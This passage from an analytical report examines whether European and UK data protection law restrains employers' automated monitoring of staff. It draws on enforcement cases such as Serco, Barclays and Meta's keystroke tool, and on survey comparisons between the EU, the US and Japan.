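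German procedure also weakens the regulator's position. Once a company objects to a fine, the public prosecutor takes over the case and the regulator can only watch, according to heise online. In this case, the regulator had also damaged its own argument by declining the company's repeated offers of an on-site inspection. Denis Lehmkemper, who now heads the authority, told heise online that German courts apply the EU's range of fines "very cautiously". The law firm Clyde & Co welcomed the reduction and concluded that challenging a fine can be worthwhile even for a company that cannot dispute the breach.

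One mitigating circumstance for the Hanover judges was that the company looked at recordings only after an incident and deleted most of them unwatched. A firm that uses software to score every message would find this hard to claim, because the software analyses even the messages of people whom nobody suspects. The firm could reply that no human reads most of the messages, but it would still have used the data.

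### The French totals

Annual totals can make enforcement against employers look much stronger than it is. The CNIL's *Sanctions and corrective measures* (2026) reports 83 sanctions in 2025 and €486.8 million in fines, but two fines, of €325 million and €150 million, made up 98% of that amount. Both concerned cookies and similar trackers on people's devices, not the monitoring of workers. The other fines totalled less than €12 million, which is below Amazon's reduced fine.

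Sixteen of the CNIL's 83 sanctions in 2025 concerned employers that filmed their staff, up from nine in 2024 and four in 2023, according to Hogan Lovells' *Overview of the CNIL’s deliberations in 2025* (2026). The public example is the department store's hidden cameras and microphones. The CNIL never publishes decisions under its simplified procedure, which produced 67 of the year's sanctions. These unpublished decisions can change the fined employer's behaviour but do little to warn other employers.

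The GDPR Enforcement Tracker, an online database, files 213 of its 3,050 European fines under employment, or about 7%. This is a rough figure, and the true share is somewhat higher because the database files Amazon's warehouse fine under industry and commerce. Even after its reduction to €900,000, the notebooksbilliger.de fine ranks sixth in the employment category.

Some smaller German cases also involved ordinary cameras. LfD Niedersachsen's examples of sanctions include a logistics company that filmed employees at individual work areas and a sole trader who filmed guests and staff. Neither case involved scores or rankings. An inspector can assess cameras more easily than software because she can see what they point at. To assess a risk score, she would need the settings, the underlying data and probably a technical expert.

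### Orders and a closed investigation in the UK

In February 2024, the UK's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), ordered Serco Leisure and its partners to stop using facial recognition and fingerprint scans to check attendance. The ICO's *Serco Leisure Operating Limited and relevant associated Trusts* (2024) states that the organisations had unlawfully processed the biometric data of more than 2,000 employees at 38 leisure facilities.

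Serco argued that it needed the scans to pay people correctly. The regulator accepted that Serco had to record attendance, but not that it had to scan faces to do so, according to TLT's *Biometric data and the impact of the ICO's latest Enforcement Notice*. Serco could have used cards or timesheets. It objected that employees could abuse these, but offered no evidence that abuse was widespread. It also wrote its assessment of legitimate interest only after it had introduced the system and the investigation had begun.

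The ICO had received only one complaint, and it started investigating because one of its own employees saw the technology in use at a Serco facility. Serco told the press that staff had welcomed the system, but it had also told staff that it expected them to use the system and could discipline those who refused. Under these conditions, a low number of complaints is weak evidence that employees agreed to the system or that it was lawful.

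The ICO's order made Serco stop using facial recognition and delete the data, which a fine alone would not have done, but it came late. The Independent's *Serco Leisure ordered to stop using facial recognition tech on workers* reports that the company said it had introduced the technology nearly five years earlier, on external legal advice, and that the ICO had known about it for some years. Serco had therefore used it for years before having to switch to something cheaper and less intrusive.

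The regulator took a milder approach to the bank Barclays, which had used software to study staff activity anonymously for 18 months. In February 2020, the bank reportedly turned on a function that let managers track individuals, including their time away from their desks. Employees protested, and the bank stopped using it within the month and informed the regulator, according to a news brief carried by Crowell & Moring. The regulator confirmed an investigation that August, according to Bloomberg Law's *Barclays Probed by U.K. Privacy Agency for Snooping on Staff* (2020).

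The investigation ended in March 2022, nearly 20 months later, with "no further action", as the ICO disclosed in reply to a freedom of information request. The ICO had advised Barclays to carry out an impact assessment if it intended to use such a system again, and to show that the monitoring would be fair, lawful and proportionate. The employees' protest had already achieved more within weeks than the investigation did, although the prospect of an investigation may have encouraged the bank to back down.

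### The UK's policy review

The British government is considering whether to change the rules. The UK government's *Make Work Pay* (2026), a consultation that ran from 8 July to 30 September, proposed three options:

- A statutory code of practice would set standards for monitoring. An employment tribunal could change compensation by up to 25% if an employer unreasonably ignored it, but only if the worker had already won another claim, such as unfair dismissal.
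- A new law would require employers to consult and negotiate with unions or elected representatives before introducing monitoring. Employers could still go ahead without an agreement.
- Non-statutory guidance would be easier to update, but employers could ignore it.

The British government has no settled preference and accepts that it might do nothing, which is less than the governing party promised. *Make Work Pay*, the response from the TUC, Britain's union federation, quotes a commitment to require consultation and negotiation "at a minimum". The government is reasonably concerned that a duty designed for one-off events, such as redundancies, would work badly for software that changes every month. But the code would do little for employees who keep their jobs, because they would rarely have a tribunal claim in which to rely on it.

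The issue remained open in December, when *UK considers future of using workplace monitoring tools* (Hodge, 2026) reported growing fears that employers were too ready to mine workers' personal information.

### Using access requests to obtain evidence

Workers can sometimes find out what an employer has recorded without going through a regulator. Article 15 of the GDPR lets them request their personal data, along with information such as why the employer uses the data and who receives it. Most of continental Europe has no general procedure for making an opponent hand over documents before trial, so an access request can serve as a substitute. Gaudio and Nogarede call the right of access one of the few GDPR rights that workers have managed to enforce fairly well.

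In 2020, a court in Palermo became the first in Italy to recognise a platform worker as an employee. The worker had used an access request to collect evidence. An office worker in a dispute over unpaid hours could request login records or shift data in the same way. Unions can also coordinate requests, because data from several workers can reveal a pattern that one worker could not prove. The international federation UNI Global Union did this for Amazon warehouse workers in several countries, with help from the privacy organisation noyb.

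In the message-scoring example, the demoted employee could ask for all the data the firm holds about her, even if she did not know that the scoring software exists. A complete answer would include her score, the alerts and the logged copying of the folder, and the dates might show that the score led the firm to investigate her. The firm could withhold parts that would harm other people's rights, such as private messages from colleagues, and it might try to protect how the software works as a trade secret. It might also leave out the score, and she would have difficulty noticing.

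The European Commission has proposed limiting this right in its planned amendments to the GDPR. Employers could refuse a request or charge for it if the worker "exploits" her rights "for purposes other than data protection". At present, they can refuse only requests that are manifestly unfounded or excessive, and the CJEU has held that people do not have to say why they want their data.

Employers have some reason to complain, because searching years of emails is expensive and a dismissed worker can use a broad request to push for a larger settlement. But the proposed wording would also cover someone who wants her own time records to prove her employer underpaid her. An employee challenging a risk score would be in a better position, because she could say she wanted to check whether the scoring was lawful, even if she also hoped to get her job back.

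The proposal has not become law. Until the member states and the European Parliament agree on a final version, workers can still use access requests to prepare a lawsuit.

### Whether few cases mean that employers comply

Employers could reply that regulators decide few cases because most monitoring is lawful, or because companies correct problems without a formal decision. There is some evidence for this. Barclays withdrew its individual tracking within weeks, and notebooksbilliger.de changed its cameras while the regulator was still investigating. In 2025, the CNIL issued 143 compliance orders, compared with 83 sanctions, although these orders covered all kinds of organisations. Works councils and labour courts also settle disputes that never reach a data protection authority.

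Other evidence suggests that many employers don't understand the law. In an OECD survey that Gaudio and Nogarede cite, 69% of employers said that their algorithmic management systems did not process workers' personal data. That is very unlikely, because the GDPR's definition of personal data covers almost any information about an identifiable person. A manager who thinks the law does not apply has no reason to write an impact assessment or check whether the monitoring is necessary.

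Serco's system also shows that a breach can last for years with hardly any complaints. In France, sanctions over filming staff quadrupled in two years after the CNIL made the subject a priority, which suggests that it had been missing cases. Employers may also have installed more cameras, but it seems more likely that the CNIL found more cases by looking harder than that unlawful filming increased fourfold.

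Regulators could test the employers' explanation by inspecting a random sample of workplaces, including some where nobody had complained. If nearly all the monitoring systems they inspected were lawful, the small number of cases would be reassuring. Complaints cannot provide that evidence, especially about software that workers do not know is there.

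## Evidence on whether the law changes what employers install

Because workplaces aren't inspected at random, the main evidence on what employers install comes from surveys of workers and managers. These surveys show that automated monitoring is common in Europe and more common in the United States. They can't easily show whether the law explains the difference, because respondents often don't know what their workplace software does and the countries differ in many other ways.

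### How many workers software monitors

An often-quoted figure from the European Working Conditions Survey 2024 is that algorithmic management affects 42.3% of workers in the EU. Interviewers for the survey spoke face to face with more than 36,600 people in 35 countries. Eurofound's *Prevalence of algorithmic management in the EU by sector (%)* (2026) counts workers as affected if they say a computer program does the task in question to a large extent or to some extent.

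The 42.3% figure combines monitoring with scheduling and task allocation. Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), which covers only employees, separates them: 19% of employees reported that a program monitors their performance, 18% that one allocates their tasks and 10% that one sets their working hours. These shares add up to 47%, so they are consistent with the older figure only if very few employees reported more than one of these uses. The two analyses may count the answers differently.

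The European Commission's research centre ran a larger telephone survey of 70,316 people in all 27 member states in late 2024 and early 2025. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) reports that employers digitally recorded the working hours of 37% of workers and the arrivals and departures of 36%. Employers generally tracked workers' location and activities less often.

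| Survey | Who answered | Monitoring | Scheduling and task allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Working Conditions Survey, 2024 | EU employees | 19%: performance | 18%: tasks; 10%: working hours |
| European Commission, 2024–25 | EU workers | 37%: working hours; 36%: entry and exit | 24%: working time |
| OECD, 2024 | Managers in France, Germany, Italy and Spain | 67% of firms: at least one tool | 69% of firms: at least one tool that instructs workers |

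The most common type of monitoring in the Commission's survey is recording when people work, which the law often requires. In 2019 the EU Court of Justice held that member states must require employers to set up a system for measuring daily working time. Eurofound also notes that complying with regulations may be a reason for using algorithmic management in finance and transport. Some laws therefore increase monitoring, so a high rate of monitoring in a country does not by itself show that employers are ignoring the rules.

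### The United States, Europe and Japan

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, surveyed employers instead of workers. *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) reports telephone interviews with 6,047 mid-level managers between June and August 2024. The managers worked in six countries, at firms with at least 20 employees, and answered questions about 15 uses of software. The survey's definition of algorithmic management included software that collects but does not analyse data on workers.

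The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* gives most of the results below. The figures on conversations come from TUAC's response to the survey.

| Share of firms using the software | United States | Four EU countries | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the 15 uses | 90% | 79% | 40% |
| To instruct workers | 90% | 69% | 25% |
| To monitor workers | 90% | 67% | 32% |
| To evaluate workers | 90% | 35% | 11% |
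| To monitor conversations, calls or emails | 55% | 6% | 8% |

American firms are about 1.3 times as likely as European firms to use software that instructs workers, and the ratio is the same for monitoring software in general. They are 2.6 times as likely to use software that evaluates workers and 9 times as likely to use software that monitors conversations. The gap is therefore widest for a practice that European law makes especially hard to justify. If European firms were simply slower to buy software, the gap should be similar for every kind of tool.

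The last row is also the closest to the message-scoring example, but the question covered the content or tone of calls as well as emails, so a call centre that analyses recordings would count. The share of European firms that score all their staff's messages is therefore probably well below 6%.

Japan's 8% is almost as low as Europe's, although Japanese employers are not generally subject to the GDPR at home. The OECD describes Japan's business sector as less digitalised, which explains part of this. Among firms that use any monitoring software, roughly 9% in Europe monitor conversations, compared with 25% in Japan and 61% in the United States. Europe's share is still the lowest, but Japan's is closer to Europe's than to that of the United States, so something other than the GDPR can also keep the share low.

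The OECD names regulation, the attitudes of firms and workers, and negotiation with staff as possible reasons why firms avoid the more sensitive tools. In every country surveyed, including the United States, fewer firms use software to punish poor performance than to reward good performance. American law barely distinguishes between the two, so something other than law must explain at least some of this restraint.

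Cost was the top reason managers in every country gave for their firms using none of these tools. Staff resistance came second in the four European countries and Japan, at 56% to 67%, according to *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace*, a study for the European Parliament (De Micheli, Dente and colleagues, 2025). In the United States, lack of skills came second. Staff resistance is partly a legal matter, because a German employee who objects may have a works council that can hold up the purchase, while most American employees can only complain or leave.

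The American figures may also be too high. Three-quarters of American managers said their firms used ten or more of the 15 tools, and very few reported fewer than eight. American firms may really adopt most of these tools together, but some managers may have said yes to any tool that sounded familiar.

### Managers who report no personal data

European answers may instead understate data collection, since 69% of the managers said their systems processed no personal data. Gaudio and Nogarede quote the OECD researchers' comment that managers probably "underestimate (or underreport) data collection".

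The survey's other results support that comment. Of the European firms, 79% used at least one of the tools and about 67% used monitoring software, so roughly 85% of users had a monitoring tool. If 69% of users reported no personal data, at least 54% of users had a monitoring tool but reported no personal data. The most common monitoring tools record working time (44% of firms) and whether workers complete their tasks (40%). A firm usually needs to know whose time it is recording, though some of the tools might produce only anonymous totals.

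This is better evidence that managers misunderstand the law than that their firms break it. A mid-level manager may never have seen the legal department's impact assessment, or may think "personal data" means only medical records or home addresses.

Misreporting also weakens the comparison with the United States. A European manager who reports that his firm analyses emails may be admitting to something unlawful, whereas an American manager usually isn't. But under-reporting could explain the whole gap only if managers at about eight of every nine European firms that monitor conversations concealed or overlooked the monitoring. That seems too many, so practice probably does differ substantially.

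### Countries with stronger and weaker rules

The GDPR applies throughout the EU, so differences between member states could show the effect of national rules. De Micheli and colleagues compare surveys from 2024, three of which covered every member state. The table uses their figures for six countries with different rules on staff representatives. In the first four, representatives can refuse to agree to certain monitoring, though in most cases they can be overruled. In France and Spain, they can only give an opinion.

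| Country | Workers affected, European Working Conditions Survey | Workers affected, Eurobarometer | Firms using it, EU-OSHA survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 50.5% | 65.6% | 20.6% |
| Germany | 38.1% | 47.5% | 16.5% |
| Italy | 47.3% | 52.8% | 7.7% |
| Netherlands | 65.9% | 41.3% | 10.7% |
| France | 37.1% | 53.1% | 19.9% |
| Spain | 41.9% | 51.8% | 12.0% |
| EU | 42.3% | 51.3% | 14.5% |

The surveys give mixed evidence on whether vetoes work. Italy and the Netherlands are well below average in the third survey, by the EU's agency for safety at work, but Dutch workers are among the most affected in Europe in the first. On a simple average, the four countries with stronger rights score higher than France and Spain in the first survey (50% against 40%), the same in the second (52%) and slightly lower in the third (14% against 16%).

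De Micheli and colleagues warn that countries rank differently across the surveys. Denmark has the highest figure in the first survey, at 70.1%, but is below the EU average in the second. The surveys also use different wording, with questions about "a computer programme" in the Working Conditions Survey, "machines, systems or computers" in EU-OSHA's, and software that partly or fully automates a task in the OECD's. In Germany, 16.5% of firms use algorithmic management according to EU-OSHA and 78% according to the OECD. This difference in method has a larger effect on the figures than any national law plausibly could.

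In the OECD's separate figures for monitoring, Germany has the lowest share of firms with monitoring software, at 64%, and France the highest, at 71%. This difference could mean that codetermination restrains employers more than consultation does. However, France also has the highest share for software that instructs workers, so French firms may use more software of all kinds.

### Industry, firm size and unions

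Differences in industry mix can produce large differences between countries in the use of algorithmic management, even if the law has no effect. According to De Micheli and colleagues, algorithmic management affects 69% of workers in financial services and 24% in agriculture. If one country's workforce were split evenly between finance and farming, and another's were 10% finance and 90% farming, the national figures would be 46.5% and 28.5%, even if employers in each industry behaved identically in both countries. A researcher who compared only those totals might attribute the 18-point difference to the second country's privacy law.

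In the EU-OSHA survey, 28% of large firms used algorithmic management, compared with 13% of the smallest. Large firms are also more likely to have unions, works councils and lawyers, so their greater use of software tends to come with more legal supervision.

This probably explains an odd result in the Working Conditions Survey. Algorithmic management affects 47% of workers whose workplace has a union or safety representative, but only 32% of those without one. De Micheli and colleagues think this is probably because workplaces with representatives are larger and more formally organised. Size may not fully explain the gap, since Burdin and colleagues found a similar pattern among firms of similar size. Neither the survey nor their data can show whether representatives made the monitoring less intrusive.

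### Meta's keystroke tool

A company that uses a tool in one country but not another allows a more direct comparison, because its industry, size and management stay the same. Meta, which owns Facebook, is the best-known recent example. Roytburg (2026) reported in April that Meta was installing software on US employees' work computers to capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots.

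Meta wanted the data to train AI models to use computers as people do. According to heise online's *Meta records employee mouse movements and keystrokes for AI training*, a spokesperson said the data was not for surveillance or performance reviews. If so, the software was not automated monitoring in the full sense, because it did not score or rank anyone. But it collected the same data as a keylogger, and the GDPR's rules on legal grounds and purpose would apply to it in Europe.

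Meta confirmed that it had installed its AI click-tracking tool only on US employees' devices, but acknowledged that the tool would also capture emails and direct messages that colleagues abroad sent to those employees, according to a Reuters report carried in Allwork.Space's *Meta’s AI Click-Tracking Tool Collects More Employee Data Than Initially Disclosed* (2026). An Irish employee's messages to a US colleague could therefore be recorded in California even if her own computer did not have the tool.

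Meta told the Irish data protection authority, its main EU regulator, that data on EU employees did not fall within the tool's "primary purpose". Kleanthi Sardeli of the privacy organisation noyb argued that even indirect capture could breach the GDPR, because employees wrote the messages to do their jobs, not to train AI. Meta had also told staff that it would separate the data from their identities and so could not find or delete one person's records. That would make it hard to honour a European employee's request for access or erasure.

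The American launch fits the theory that European law deterred Meta, but it doesn't prove it, because a company may also test a tool first where it has its headquarters and most of its engineers. The reports establish where Meta installed the software, but not its reasons for installing it there.

The reasons the tool stopped in the United States are clearer. A security failure and an employee protest led Meta to suspend it, without an order from a regulator. More than 1,800 employees signed a petition against the tool, and in June Meta let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta suspended the programme on 22 June while it investigated how sensitive employee data had become accessible throughout the company. By mid-September it was still suspended, and Meta indicated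 that participation would be optional if it returned, according to *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (Business Standard, 2026).

### What vendors sell in Europe

Gaudio and Nogarede argue that vendors often sell intrusive software in the EU, with default functions that are very hard to reconcile with data minimisation and fairness. They cite three studies by Wolfie Christl, from 2021, 2023 and 2024. This is some evidence that European law does not strongly influence employers' choices, because if it did, vendors would have a reason to sell less intrusive products.

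Defaults matter because a busy IT department may leave them unchanged. But a product's availability does not show how many European firms buy it or which functions they turn on. Microsoft uses pseudonyms by default, so not all vendors choose the most intrusive settings. Researchers would learn more by comparing the settings of the same product in Europe and the United States.

The GDPR gives vendors only an indirect reason to change their software, because an employer that decides to monitor its staff carries most of the legal responsibility. The AI Act's ban on emotion recognition gives them a direct reason, because a company that sells a banned system can be fined. The OECD finished its interviews about six months before that ban took effect, so its results cannot show whether such products have since disappeared from European workplaces.

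### The case that the law constrains employers

The best argument for the law's influence is that European firms differ most from American ones where European law is most demanding, which is when employers read private messages or use data to make decisions about individuals. Very few European firms say they monitor conversations, and about a third evaluate workers by software, compared with nine in ten American firms. European firms do not lack computers or willing managers, since two-thirds have monitoring software and more than two-thirds have software that instructs workers.

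Prevalence surveys would also miss much of what the law achieves. A German firm might have a works agreement that turns off individual rankings and deletes data after 30 days, while an American firm might use the same program with every function on and keep the data indefinitely. Managers at both firms would report using monitoring software. Similarly, in the French case, Amazon could keep using its scanners and indicators but could not justify storing every indicator for 31 days. Systems that a company's lawyers reject before purchase would be even harder to detect.

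### The case that it mainly produces paperwork

A sceptic could argue that most European firms monitor workers anyway, and that the law mainly adds paperwork. In the OECD survey, nearly 90% of managers said their firms had at least one safeguard for these systems. The most common was a set of guidelines, which a firm can write without changing any settings. Many firms in countries that don't require safeguards also have them, so their existence is weak evidence that the law is working.

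The 69% who reported no personal data strengthen this argument. If most managers don't recognise that the GDPR applies, what their legal department has written may have little effect on how they use the software. Gaudio and Nogarede suspect significant non-compliance, and employers have little reason to fear discovery because there have been few enforcement cases.

The gap in monitoring between Europe and the United States could have causes other than the GDPR. European workers may resist monitoring more strongly, their managers may dislike it, and stricter dismissal law may make employee scores less useful. In the last case, the law would still matter, but through employment protection rather than the rules on monitoring.

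The paperwork argument is persuasive for working-time records and ordinary activity logs, which are widespread in Europe despite the rules. It is weaker for message scanning, where the difference of 55% to 6% is too large to dismiss as misreporting. The legal risk of reading staff emails probably explains some of that difference, but the surveys cannot show whether most of it comes from the GDPR, works councils, criminal laws on the secrecy of communications or distaste for the practice.

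### What a convincing test would need

No study seems to compare workplaces before and after a monitoring law took effect. A July 2025 commentary in Tech Policy Press argued that researchers and policymakers lacked the data to understand how workplace AI affects workers, partly because existing surveys concentrate on automation and productivity. Eurofound has also called for more research into how companies implement these systems. An experiment like Milanez's in three German firms can show how a change in settings affects workers, but not what employers will install when nobody is studying them.

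To estimate a law's effect, researchers would need to measure what the same kinds of firms use before and after the law changes, and do the same for similar firms the law does not cover. Suppose 10% of employers in both California and comparable states use software that infers emotions. A year after California's ban takes effect, the share is 6% in California and 12% in the other states. California's share fell by four percentage points, but it would probably have risen to 12% without the ban, so the best estimate of the ban's effect is a reduction of six points.

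That ban starts on 1 January 2027, which leaves little time to collect the first set of figures. Researchers could also use the Platform Work Directive, because only four member states met its December 2026 deadline. They could compare what the same delivery platform does to couriers in Italy and in a country that missed the deadline. The comparison would fail if the platform changed its software across the EU at once, or if the countries that met the deadline were already stricter.

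The sample would have to be large, because the most intrusive tools are rare. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a fall in use from 6% to 3% of firms requires about 750 firms in each year, and detecting a fall from 6% to 5% requires about 8,000. The OECD interviewed roughly 1,000 managers per country. A survey of that size could detect the effect of a law that halved the monitoring of conversations, but would probably miss a modest effect.

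Researchers would need to know which monitoring functions are on, how long the firm keeps the data, who looks at it and whether it leads to discipline. They would also have to check for substitutes, such as a list of angry words that replaces a banned classifier. Asking managers whether they have a tool would not be enough, since many seem unsure what their tools do. Vendors of cloud software could probably supply part of this information by publishing how many customers in each country have switched on each monitoring function. These counts would not depend on managers' understanding of personal data, though they would not show what managers do with the results.
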